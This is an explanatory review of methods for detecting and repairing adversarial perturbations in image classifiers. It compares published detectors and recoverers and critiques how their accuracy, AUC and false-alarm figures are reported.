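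A related version won the defence track of a 2017 competition against 106 other teams. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) cites that win as evidence that denoising can work against attackers with no access to the model, but notes that such defences have failed against attackers who know about them. The attacks in the tables above did not take the recoverer into account. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reports that attacking the recoverer and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0% with a perturbation of 4 levels.

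### Filtering instead of adding

*AdvFilter* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the correction with a separate filter for each pixel. The network outputs a small grid of weights for every colour value, and the repaired value is the weighted sum of the pixels under the grid. With a 3 × 3 grid, the network outputs 27 numbers per pixel, compared with three for negative noise. The fixed average that Li and Li used to repair images is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

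A filter can sometimes remove a perturbation without estimating it. If four neighbouring pixels should all be 0.50 and the attack makes them 0.47, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.53, averaging adjacent pairs restores 0.50. A network that predicts the noise must get its sign right at every pixel. At the edge of an object, the filter needs unequal weights to avoid mixing the object with the background.

Huang and colleagues trained both designs on 60,000 pairs, made by attacking 5,000 ImageNet pictures with PGD at 12 strengths. Both used a U-Net, with only the output layer changed. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-style photographs and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Attack strengths are on the 0–1 scale.

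| Recoverer and training loss | Photographs, 0.001 | House numbers, 0.01 | House numbers, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 33.8% | 92.5% |
| Negative noise, pixels | 29.5% | 34.5% | 92.5% |
| Filter, pixels | 48.4% | 55.3% | 92.5% |
| Negative noise, features | 53.2% | 51.1% | 89.1% |
| Filter, features | 54.9% | 86.9% | 91.1% |

The filter did better in every comparison on attacked images here, though with feature training its lead on photographs was under two points. Negative noise trained on pixels barely changed the classifier's predictions. The range of attack strengths, from 0.0001 to 0.5, may be partly responsible. If every pixel moves by the full bound, the three strongest settings contribute 90% of the pixel error in the attacked images, so repairing faint attacks does little to reduce that error.

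On the photographs, none of the four recoverers got more than 0.4% of images right at a perturbation strength of 0.01. Another version of the filter, which appears to differ in the strengths used for training, got 52.5% right, but it cut accuracy on clean photographs from 91.3% to 79.1%. Huang and colleagues found that the filter's results depended on the strengths in its training data. Their final design combines two filters and adjusts the mixture to the apparent strength of the perturbation. Diffusion purification, which *Divide and Conquer* (2025) describes as adding noise to an image and then recovering a clean version, requires a similar choice of how much noise to add.

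### Keeping the estimated perturbation

*Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2022) trains a U-Net to extract the adversarial perturbation from an image. Subtracting the U-Net's output repairs the image, and a second network uses the same output to decide whether the image was attacked.

The U-Net's loss adds two terms with equal weight: the mean squared error between the extracted and true perturbations, and the cross-entropy between the target model's predictions for the repaired and clean images. With equal weights, the cross-entropy can easily dominate. A perturbation of 0.03 at every pixel gives a squared error of 0.0009 if the network extracts nothing, while a repaired image with only a 10% probability for the correct class gives a cross-entropy of 2.3.

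| Dataset and target model | Clean | Attacked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 67.27% | 19.35% | 67.60% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 65.78% | 18.17% | 57.27% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 79.47% | 19.42% | 63.68% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 66.73% | 5.69% | 53.78% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.47% | 5.80% | 52.62% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 60.13% | 24.47% | 51.29% |

Recovery restored between about three-quarters and all of the lost accuracy, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't generally match the originals. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were weak even before the attacks, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other recovery methods. Dong and colleagues call the method "model-free" because it doesn't query the target model when recovering images, but training still needs that model to make the attacks and compute the cross-entropy.

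*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) describes REDRL, a system that also identifies which attack made the perturbation. REDRL predicts the whole clean image and subtracts it from the input to estimate the perturbation. The U-Net has skip connections, which carry data past some of the layers. REDRL omits them so that the perturbation has no direct route to the output.

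REDRL trains on four losses at once:

1. The recovered picture should match the clean one in its pixels.
2. It should also match in the features that a separate VGG-16 computes.
3. The target model should give both pictures the same class.
4. A second network, given the attacked picture and the estimated perturbation, should name the attack or answer "clean".

On CIFAR-10, the second network classified 57.5% of images correctly when it received only the input image, and 94.2% when it also received the estimated perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, adding the estimated perturbation raised accuracy from 59.4% to 85.5%.

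But the estimate may not match the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, REDRL recognised 75.3% of DeepFool images, compared with only 64.0% for a network given the true perturbations. The fourth loss also trains the recoverer, so the recoverer may learn to alter its output in ways that make each attack easier to identify.

Repair worked much better on the smaller images. With ResNet-50, it raised accuracy under PGD from 2.1% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.3% to 37.8% on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 65.1%. Souri and colleagues present the system as a way to study attacks and say they don't intend it as a defence.

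In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) also study what an investigator can learn after an attack. They first trained an ordinary denoiser on pairs of adversarial and clean images, using pixel error alone. The target model gave the denoised image the same class as the clean original only 42.8% of the time.

Their own method adds two checks to the loss. The classifier should give the recovered picture and the clean original the same class. In addition, moving the estimated perturbation onto the clean original should reproduce the attack:

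x + (x' − x̂) should get the same class as x'

Repair A shows why both checks are useful. It removed the perturbation (−0.02, +0.02, −0.03, +0.04). Adding this to the clean picture gives a score of −0.19, so the output is "dog", as in the attack. Repair A therefore passes the second check, but it fails the first because the repaired picture is still classified as "dog".

Gong and colleagues also vary the training images by cropping them or pasting a piece of one into another. They apply the same change to both images in a pair so that the perturbation still lines up. They avoid blurring because it would hide the details the network has to learn. If cropping or pasting changes the classifier's original prediction, they leave the pair out of the two class checks.

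### The labels that each recoverer needs

Liao and colleagues call their pixel, feature and logit versions unsupervised because training uses no class labels. Li and colleagues would call them supervised, since every attacked picture comes with its clean version. In the table, the recoverer that Liao and colleagues train on class labels needs only attacked pictures and their classes, while all the others train on pairs of attacked and clean pictures.

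| Recoverer | Human class labels | Labels for each attack | Classifier used in the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, pixels | No | No | None |
| Liao and colleagues, features or logits | No | No | Target model |
| Liao and colleagues, class labels | Yes | No | Target model |
| Huang and colleagues, pixels | No | No | None |
| Huang and colleagues, features | No | No | Target model |
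| Dong and colleagues | No | Clean or attacked, for the detector | Target model |
| Souri and colleagues | No | Name of the attack | Target model and VGG-16 |
| Gong and colleagues | No | No | Target model or a substitute |

As with detectors, the program that runs the attacks can record each adversarial image's clean partner and the name of the attack. The target model's answers can stand in for class labels, but the recovery network then also learns to reproduce that model's mistakes on clean images. Access to the classifier is harder to replace, because training on features or logits requires its weights, or at least gradients through it. The shop that pays a vendor for each answer would therefore have to train on a local substitute.

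### Pictures that nobody attacked

Most images that reach a deployed recoverer are probably clean, so a small loss of accuracy on them can outweigh a large gain on attacked ones. Suppose a recoverer lowers clean accuracy by c and raises accuracy under attack by g. If a share p of the images is attacked, using it on every image pays only when

p · g > (1 − p) · c, that is, when p > c / (c + g)

The 16-level results from Liao and colleagues give these break-even points, counting every mistake as equally costly.

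| Recoverer | Clean accuracy lost | Attacked accuracy gained | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, trained on pixels | 18.4 points | 22.3 points | 45% |
| Noise, trained on pixels | 1.4 points | −0.6 points | Never worthwhile |
| Noise, trained on logits | 0.5 points | 54.8 points | 0.9% |
| Noise, trained on class labels | 1.8 points | 58.8 points | 3.0% |

The photo-upload site had a few hundred adversarial pictures among a million. If there were 300, the logit-trained recoverer would correct about 164 answers and spoil about 5,000. A detector in front would help, because only flagged pictures would go through the recoverer. If it caught 90% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate, the system would correct about 148 answers and spoil 250, assuming that repair harms flagged clean pictures as often as others. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would spoil only 50. Site operators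 who fear one successful attack more than many ordinary mistakes might accept either rate.

*Saliuitl* (2025) takes this approach with adversarial patches, which cover part of the picture with an obvious pattern. It first checks for an attack, and only then locates the patch and fills in the area it covers. The paper compares defences at the same rate of lost predictions, so a method can't look better by losing more of them.

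Training on clean pictures should also reduce the damage. Each clean picture is paired with itself, so the correct negative noise is zero. Dong and colleagues include such pairs, while the training set of Liao and colleagues contained only attacked images. In the results Souri and colleagues report for four classifiers on two datasets, repair never changed clean accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

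A recovery network can visibly damage images while barely changing classification accuracy. The pixel-trained negative-noise network of Huang and colleagues left accuracy on clean photographs almost unchanged, at 91.4% compared with 91.3%. But its image-quality score of 31.8 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 0.026 per colour value, more than twice the largest change a 0.01 attack could make. The repaired photographs could therefore be worse than the originals for a person viewing them or for another program measuring their fine texture.

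Builders who expect perturbations no larger than a certain size can limit the correction to that size. With a limit of 0.01, the recoverer can't change any pixel of a clean image by more than 0.01. The limit would also rule out repairs like C, which work by making larger changes than the attack did.

The remaining option is to adapt the classifier to the recovered images. *Trans-defense* (2025) restores images with a network that combines coarse and fine detail through cross-attention, then retrains the classifier on the denoised images. This could recover accuracy otherwise lost to blurring or leftover noise, but it requires the ability to retrain the target model.

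## Scoring detectors and recoverers

A detector can miss an attacked image or flag a clean one, and a recoverer can leave an attack in place or damage a clean image. A single percentage can hide either kind of mistake, so readers of a results table have to check which images the percentage covers.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and accuracy

A test on labelled images gives four counts. TP is the number of attacked images that the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of clean images it flags, and TN is the number it passes. The usual scores are

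detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

The detection rate uses only attacked images, and the false alarm rate uses only clean ones. Accuracy combines the two groups, so it also depends on the proportion of each in the test set.

Suppose a detector gives three attacked images the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean images the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

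| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 67% | 0% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 25% | 71% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 25% | 86% |

The highest and lowest thresholds have the same accuracy, but one misses an attack and the other raises a false alarm.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the share of attacked-clean pairs in which the detector gives the attacked image the higher score. Only one of the 12 pairs here is in the wrong order, with the attacked image at 0.4 and the clean one at 0.6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 92%.

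The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it weights all false alarm rates equally, including those nobody would accept. For example, a detector that scores 90% of attacked images above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image has an AUC of 90%, and it can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. A detector that scores every attacked image above 90% of the clean images but below the other 10% also has an AUC of 90%, but it catches no attacks until it has flagged a tenth of the clean images.

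*MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of detectors, reports the AUC and the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. Choosing by that false alarm rate would give a busy website the wrong detector. The detector with no false alarms at 90% detection has to flag nearly every clean image to reach 95%, while the other needs to flag only 10% of them. A site that can tolerate a false alarm rate of 1% should compare detectors by their detection rates at 1%.

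### The fuzzy detector on familiar attacks

In their fuzzy-prediction paper, Li and colleagues call two different formulas the "detection rate". The one for attacked images is accuracy. The one for clean images is TP / (TP + TN), which includes both kinds of correct answer but no mistakes. A perfect detector would score 50% on it if the test set had equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Li and colleagues report 94.2% for clean images, so this figure is more likely the share of clean images the detector passed, which would make the false alarm rate 5.8%.

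The scores for attacked images probably exclude clean images, which would make accuracy and detection rate the same number. An older fuzzy system in the same comparison scores 9.2% on BIM. If half the test images had been clean, reversing all its answers would have given 90.8% accuracy.

The table shows the results on ILSVRC when the training and test images came from the same attack. The fuzzy detector here is the version built on YOLOX-L, an object-detection network. DTBA is the radio attack that Li and colleagues score as a detector. HM, the strongest competing method, measures how deep an image's features lie within the distribution of the data.

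| Attack | DTBA | HM | Fuzzy detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| PGD | 79.1% | 83.6% | 87.0% |
| SSAH | 74.6% | 79.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepFool | 36.8% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| BIM | 35.3% | 76.9% | 88.5% |
| CW | 36.5% | 80.1% | 85.9% |
| JSMA | 40.2% | 86.7% | 91.4% |

The fuzzy detector catches 84.6% to 91.4% of the images from each attack, while DTBA catches 35.3% to 79.8%. Its lead over HM is much smaller, at 1.7 points on FGSM and 11.6 on BIM. Averaged over the seven attacks, it catches 88.2% of the images and HM catches 82.8%.

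This comparison doesn't include false alarm rates for the rival detectors, so a low score might only reflect a stricter threshold. The 2023 conference paper by Li and colleagues does report results on clean images for some of them. If its figures mean the same thing as those in the later paper, DTBA passed 86.8% of clean ILSVRC images and the fuzzy detector passed 91.0%. DTBA was therefore worse on both clean and attacked images, so moving its threshold could not have closed the gap.

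The 2024 detector's published average over all four datasets is 88.6%, but that figure includes its score on clean images. Its average on the seven attacks alone is 87.8%. Li and colleagues write, about their ImageNet-R results, that the detector is even better at classifying attacked images than clean ones. Averaged over the four datasets, however, it scores higher on clean images, at 94.2%.

### When attacks are rare

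Suppose a photo-upload service receives 100,000 images and one in every 1,000 is attacked. With a detection rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 5.8%, the expected result is:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 5,794 | 94,106 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,882 | 94,118 | 100,000 |

Only 1.5% of the alarms are real. A person who spent ten seconds on each flagged picture would need more than 16 hours to find 88 attacks. The detector's accuracy is 94.2%, lower than the 99.9% a program would get by never flagging anything.

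For a share p of attacked images, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Test sets are often half attacked images, and on such a set 94% of the fuzzy detector's alarms would be real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only half its alarms would be real if about 6% of incoming images were attacked. The share of real alarms on a half-attacked test set therefore greatly overstates how reliable a detector's alarms will be in service, where attacks are rarer.

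If attacks stay at one in 1,000 images, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.09% before half the alarms are real. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of images. A test with 10,000 clean images would produce only about nine false alarms, so chance alone could easily move the estimate by half. But these images need no labelling beyond the assumption that they are clean, and a service can collect them cheaply from a trusted source.

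Flagging an image only when two detectors both flag it would help if their errors were unrelated. Two detectors with these rates would then leave 77 real alarms and 336 false ones. In practice, both tend to misclassify the same unusual images, especially if they were trained on the same data.

At the original rates, the detector still reduces the share of attacked images from one in 1,000 to about one in 7,800 among the images it passes. This may be useful if flagged images go to an automatic recoverer or a slower check, but not if they go to a person or the service rejects them outright.

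### Scoring a repaired image

Pixel error, usually the mean squared difference from the clean original, is hard to judge without something to compare it with. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) reports that an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, reproduces clean images with a mean squared error of 0.00051 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00128 on ImageNet. It describes the rebuilt images as very similar to the originals. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an FGSM attack with a strength of 0.008 causes an error of at most 0.000064. The autoencoder's error on clean images is about eight times that maximum for CIFAR-10 and twenty times for ImageNet, so its rebuilt images are further from the originals than the attacked images are.

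A recoverer that returned every FGSM image unchanged would have a much lower pixel error than this autoencoder, even though it would repair nothing. Any table of pixel errors should therefore include the error of the adversarial images before recovery as a baseline.

Restored class accuracy is the share of attacked images that the target model classifies correctly after repair, which is usually what the user of a classifier cares about. Papers calculate it in several ways. Suppose the target model correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images, and an attack then fools it on 600 of those 800. The recoverer fixes 450 of the 600, but it makes the model misclassify 20 of the 200 that it still got right after the attack. The 200 images that the model got wrong from the start stay wrong.

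| What the score counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on all attacked pictures | (450 + 180) / 1,000 | 63% |
| Successful attacks that the recoverer fixed | 450 / 600 | 75% |
| Lost accuracy that came back | (63 − 20) / (80 − 20) | 72% |

All three scores describe the same recoverer. The 75% is the highest because it leaves out the images that the repair spoiled, and the 63% is the lowest because it includes images that the target model could never classify. Readers can calculate the first and third scores from three numbers: accuracy on clean images, on attacked images and on repaired images. A fourth number, accuracy on clean images that have gone through the recoverer, shows how much the recoverer damages them.

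### What counts as a correctly recovered pixel?

The 2024 recovery paper by Li and colleagues measures "the ratio of correctly recovered pixels to all pixels" instead of using either of these scores. It doesn't report how often a classifier labels the repaired images correctly.

In the comparison on familiar attacks, Li and colleagues' recoverer averages 72.3% and Bana and colleagues' method 70.3%, or 70.1% and 68.0% when clean images are excluded. Only the attacks are familiar, because the training images came from COCO and CIFAR-10 and the test images from ImageNet-R. The recoverer's lead varies from 0.9 points on CW to 3.5 on SSAH. Li and colleagues don't give the spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell whether another run would change the order on some attacks.

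These percentages depend on how close a pixel has to be to count as correct, and the paper doesn't state this tolerance. The table shows what a program would score by returning each image unchanged, with the tolerance in levels on the 0–255 scale. It uses the published attack settings and assumes the images are ordinary 8-bit files. For JSMA, it also assumes the setting γ = 0.02 limits the share of colour values that the attack may change, so the changed values could be spread over at most 6% of the pixels.

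| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, exact match required | 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | At least 94% |
| Untouched, within 2 levels | 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | At least 94% |
| Untouched, within 3 levels | 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | At least 94% |
| Highest published score | 87.9% | 65.9% | 80.0% | 72.4% |

On clean and JSMA images, leaving the image unchanged scores higher than every method in the published comparison, whatever the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 levels, a difference too small for most people to see, it also scores higher on FGSM and PGD images. Li and colleagues' own recoverer has all the highest published scores. If the score is simply a count of correct pixels, their recoverer gets about 12% of the pixels wrong in a clean image.

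The description of the test raises another doubt, because the score as defined compares the reconstruction with the input image, which for an attacked picture would be the attacked version. A program that returned its input unchanged would always score 100%. Li and colleagues probably meant the clean original, since matching the attacked picture would reward a recoverer for keeping the perturbation.

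The pattern across attacks is also odd for a pixel count. The recoverer scores 87.9% on clean images but only 61.8% on CW images, even though a CW image should be very close to its original. The score for PGD is 14 points higher than for FGSM, although PGD changes pixels more at these settings. Either tiny changes in the input greatly change the recoverer's output, or the scoring program counts something other than matching pixels. The results table is headed "DR", which the same team's detection papers use as the abbreviation for detection rate.

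Anyone with the trained recoverer could test whether it works in practice by passing the repaired images through the target model and measuring how often the model classifies them correctly.

### How the rival methods entered the tables

Li and colleagues reproduced a dozen methods and ran them all on the same data, which makes the comparison fairer. Few authors could test that many methods without reproducing them. But a team usually knows its own method best and spends the most time tuning it. Li and colleagues searched for good loss settings for their fuzzy detector on each dataset and attack, and they don't describe a similar search for the other methods.

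The recovery comparison marks five rivals as supervised. Only the method of Bana and colleagues was designed to repair images.

| Method | Original purpose | Average score in the recovery comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ESMAF | Detection, by training classifiers on clean and attacked data | 51.0% |
| SSAE | Detection, from an autoencoder's activations and errors | 54.1% |
| sim-DNN | Detection, by similarity to stored examples | 59.0% |
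| DTBA | Attack on radio-signal classifiers | 63.8% |
| Bana and colleagues | Recovery | 70.3% |

The other four had to be adapted to produce a repaired image before they could be scored by recovered pixels. SSAE already contains an autoencoder, which rebuilds its input, but the paper doesn't explain how the others produced an image. Their low scores may reflect these adaptations and shouldn't count as evidence about supervised recovery in general. The table includes none of the recoverers by Liao, Huang, Dong or Souri and their colleagues, although all of them came out between 2017 and 2022.

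The "supervised" mark is doubtful for two of the five. SSAE, from a 2020 paper by Celia Cintas and colleagues, uses subset scanning, which searches a network's activations for a group that looks unusual compared with those of normal inputs. Akinwande, Cintas and colleagues (2020) apply subset scanning to sound recordings in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*. They describe their method as unsupervised, needing neither labelled examples nor advance knowledge of the attack. All four researchers also worked on SSAE, so this is strong but indirect evidence that SSAE doesn't learn from attacked images either.

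Soares, Angelov and Suri developed sim-DNN, and two of them also co-wrote the papers that use it as a baseline. Li and colleagues describe it as comparing each image with prototypes, or typical examples, and detecting an attack when the similarity is low. This could work with clean prototypes alone, perhaps chosen using class labels, and the description doesn't mention training on attacked images. Whether the mark is right for sim-DNN depends on which labels "supervised" refers to, and the table doesn't specify.

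If both methods learn only from clean images, the comparison contains two supervised defences, ESMAF and the method of Bana and colleagues. Their averages are 19 points apart, so these two results can't support a general statement about how supervised methods perform.

Some figures also recur between the two fuzzy papers. In the 2023 paper, ESMAF has these detection scores:

| | FGSM | PGD | SSAH |
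|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 79.7% | 75.6% | 71.8% |

In the 2024 paper, the same six figures appear under AAE, an adversarial autoencoder. The figures for the two methods differ on COCO and ILSVRC. ESMAF isn't in any of the 2024 tables, but the text still reports that the fuzzy detector improves on it by 7.9 points on PGD images from CIFAR-10, which matches the 2023 table. In the 2024 table, the fuzzy detector scores 10.3 points above AAE on the same images.

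On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-R, DTBA, sim-DNN and two other rivals also have the same scores in both papers, to the first decimal place, although the stated attack strengths were random in 2023 and fixed in 2024. The fuzzy detector's scores rose by two to three points. Neither paper explains the repeated figures. Without an explanation, the fuzzy detector's larger lead in 2024 is not reliable evidence of an improvement.

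### Comparisons by other teams

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors in the same environment and published the code. They counted only attacks that fooled the target model. The table shows averages over 18 white-box attack settings on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacked images in training | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Activations in each layer and how they change between layers | None | 78.7% | 10.1% |
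| LID | How the nearest clean neighbours are spread | The attack under test | 67.1% | 10.0% |
| SFAD | Several confidence checks on the model's features | None | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| NSS | Statistics typical of natural photographs | PGD only | 47.9% | 6.6% |
| KD+BU | Density of clean data nearby, and the model's uncertainty | The attack under test | 46.3% | 3.9% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in the model's answer when the image is simplified | None | 43.9% | 5.1% |
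| DNR | Confidence of extra classifiers on the later layers | None | 27.2% | 10.0% |
| MagNet | Error of an autoencoder | None | 10.1% | 0.8% |

NIC has the best average here even though it trains only on clean images, while Aldahdooh and colleagues write that supervised detectors generally do better on attacks they have learned. NIC is also one of the most computationally demanding detectors, because it needs classifiers for every layer. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite ImageNet results from the original NIC paper, in which it had a false alarm rate of 14.6% and added up to 28% to the running time.

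Averages also hide large differences between attacks. LID caught 53.0% of FGSM images at a strength of 8 levels, 81.2% at 16 and 94.2% at 32. For the weakest PGD setting, it caught nothing and raised no false alarms, so it had evidently learned to classify every image as clean. An AUC would show whether its scores still ranked attacked images above clean ones. If they did, a different threshold could have improved detection.

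MagNet's 10.1% reflects only its detector, because Aldahdooh and colleagues tested that part without the recoverer. They point out that the recoverer can often remove the small perturbations that the detector misses. Someone choosing a complete system should therefore count the attacked images that still lead to a wrong answer after both parts have run, and the clean images that the system rejects or spoils.

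Granese and colleagues use a stricter rule. They attack each test image in several ways, discard the attempts that fail to fool the classifier, and count the image as detected only if the detector catches every remaining version. If a detector catches each of four versions 90% of the time, and the misses are unrelated, it catches all four about 66% of the time. Scores under this rule fall as the tester adds attacks, so they are comparable only between detectors tested on the same attacks.

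Some of the attacks replace the usual loss with another objective, such as Gini impurity, which is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The Gini attack therefore pushes images towards the region where the classifier is least certain. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had an average AUC of 92.8% against L1-bounded attacks that used the usual loss, but 73.5% against those that used Gini impurity. Feature squeezing doesn't train on attacked images, so the drop can't come from a mismatch between training and test attacks.

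The results below average over the groups of attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, false alarms at 95% detection | MNIST, AUC | MNIST, false alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 71.8% | 66.1% | 90.7% | 29.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 66.4% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 71.3% |
| MagNet | 64.6% | 69.7% | 93.4% | 29.8% |
| LID | 64.0% | 81.8% | 85.4% | 41.1% |
| KD+BU | 53.0% | 95.2% | 51.5% | 93.9% |

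On CIFAR-10, even the best of these detectors would have to flag two-thirds of clean images to catch 95% of attacked ones under this rule. These attackers also didn't know which detector they faced, so an adaptive attack could evade detection even more often.

Both comparisons predate the fuzzy detector, so neither includes it. Its scores on ILSVRC cover a narrow range, from 84.6% to 91.4%, while most of the detectors that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested varied widely from attack to attack. The networks, images and settings were different, so the contrast doesn't show that the fuzzy scores are too high. Testing the fuzzy detector in the published test environment, with weak and strong versions of each attack, would be a much better check than another comparison by the detector's designers.

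The two comparisons also differ on LID and NSS. On CIFAR-10, LID is well ahead of NSS in the results of Aldahdooh and colleagues but behind it in those of Granese and colleagues. The two studies used different scoring rules and also trained the detectors differently. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a new LID detector for each attack and tested it on that attack, but trained NSS only on PGD images. LID lost its lead when Granese and colleagues trained both detectors on a single PGD setting.

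## Testing on attacks and images the system was not trained on

LID no longer outperformed NSS when Granese and colleagues stopped training it on the attack they were testing. Once a system is deployed, attackers may use an algorithm missing from its training data, users may submit new kinds of images, and the owner may replace the classifier. Any of these changes can lower the system's score, and each needs a different remedy.

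### Holding out an attack, a dataset or a target model

A tester holds out an attack by training the system without it, then running that attack on new pictures from the same dataset against the same target model. To hold out a dataset, the tester keeps the attacks and the target model but takes the test pictures from a dataset that supplied no training images. To hold out a target model, the tester runs the same attack on the same pictures against a different classifier.

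The following invented scores show why these tests need to be separate.

| Attack | Dataset | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 90% | 90% |
| Unseen | Seen | 86% | 78% |
| Seen | Unseen | 78% | 86% |
| Unseen | Unseen | 70% | 70% |

Detector A loses 4 points on the new attack and 12 on the new dataset. It loses 20 when both change, more than the sum, because each change makes the other harder to cope with. Detector B loses more on the new attack than on the new dataset. A tester who ran only the first and last tests couldn't tell the detectors apart, because both would score 90% and then 70%. The builder of A should collect more varied clean pictures and attack them, while the builder of B needs more kinds of attack.

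Testing every combination of attack and dataset takes many training runs. With seven attacks and four datasets, holding out each attack in turn takes seven runs, holding out each dataset takes four, and holding out each combination takes 28.

An attack that was left out of training can also closely resemble one that was included. At the settings that Li, Angelov and Suri publish, PGD shifts nearly every pixel by a fixed amount, as FGSM does, so a detector trained on FGSM has already been trained on very similar perturbations. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, point out that in the code of Lee and colleagues, the number given as PGD's strength sets only the size of each step. The whole perturbation is much larger, which makes it easier to detect. If a seen attack and an unseen one are tested at different strengths,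 a difference in detection could come from the strength rather than from whether the detector was trained on the attack.

Testing a detector on the same mixture of attacks it was trained on doesn't show how well it handles unseen ones either. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on several attacks and scores it on each, but describes the result as robustness to multiple attacks, since the detector has seen them all. For a harder test, it trains a detector only on white-box attacks and tests it on black-box ones, then does the reverse.

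The tester also has to decide whether to reset the detection threshold for a new dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold on clean images, aiming for a false alarm rate of 2%, and reports results separately for a familiar dataset, a new dataset and a new attack. If the new dataset contains busier images, a threshold chosen on the old one may flag far more than 2% of the clean images. Resetting it requires only clean images from the new dataset, so the tester should report results with both thresholds.

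### The comparison behind the claim about labels

The main evidence that supervised methods perform poorly under new conditions comes from two tests in the 2024 recovery paper by Li and colleagues. In the first, the training and test images were made with the same attack. In the second, the training images were made with a different attack, picked at random. Both tests used training images from COCO and CIFAR-10 and test images from ImageNet-R. Because the test dataset was new in both, comparing the results should in principle isolate the effect of an unseen attack.

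The scores below are averages over clean images and all seven attacks. Each score is the share of pixels recovered, though the details of this measure are unclear.

| Method | How the paper marks it | Seen attack | Unseen attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMAF | Supervised | 51.0% | 39.0% | −12.0 |
| SSAE | Supervised | 54.1% | 43.1% | −11.0 |
| sim-DNN | Supervised | 59.0% | 45.4% | −13.6 |
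| DTBA | Supervised | 63.8% | 48.3% | −15.5 |
| Bana and colleagues | Supervised | 70.3% | 56.9% | −13.4 |
| SimCat | Self-supervised | 66.6% | 65.0% | −1.6 |
| DRR | Self-supervised | 71.0% | 70.7% | −0.3 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 69.7% | 70.0% | +0.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Self-supervised | 72.3% | 70.8% | −1.5 |

SimCat identifies types of attack from the features of a general image model, and DRR is an autoencoder built to expose adversarial images. DINOv2 is a general image model pre-trained on ordinary pictures. The scores of four other general models in the comparison changed by 0.2 points or less.

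The gap between the two groups is wide, and Li and colleagues conclude that supervised models perform much worse on unseen attacks while self-supervised ones stay consistent. They think this is because self-supervised learning captures the underlying structure of the data, which still helps when conditions change. But the detailed scores fit this explanation poorly.

### Clean pictures fell too

For the five supervised methods, the average score on clean pictures fell by 9.4 to 11.9 points from the first test to the second, although it should have stayed about the same. Clean pictures contain no attack, so for them the second test should change only which attack the recoverer trained on, and both tests draw their training attacks from the same seven.

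| Method | Fall on clean pictures | Average fall on attacked pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMAF | 9.4 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| SSAE | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| sim-DNN | 11.7 | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| DTBA | 10.3 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Bana and colleagues | 11.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Something other than the test attack seems to have lowered the supervised scores, perhaps a different training set, a poor training run or an unusually unhelpful training attack. If it affected clean and attacked pictures equally, the last column estimates how much the unseen attack itself lowered each score. By that estimate, the score fell by 1.8 points for the method of Bana and colleagues and by 1.7 for the recoverer that Li and colleagues propose, so the two methods handled the attack about equally well.

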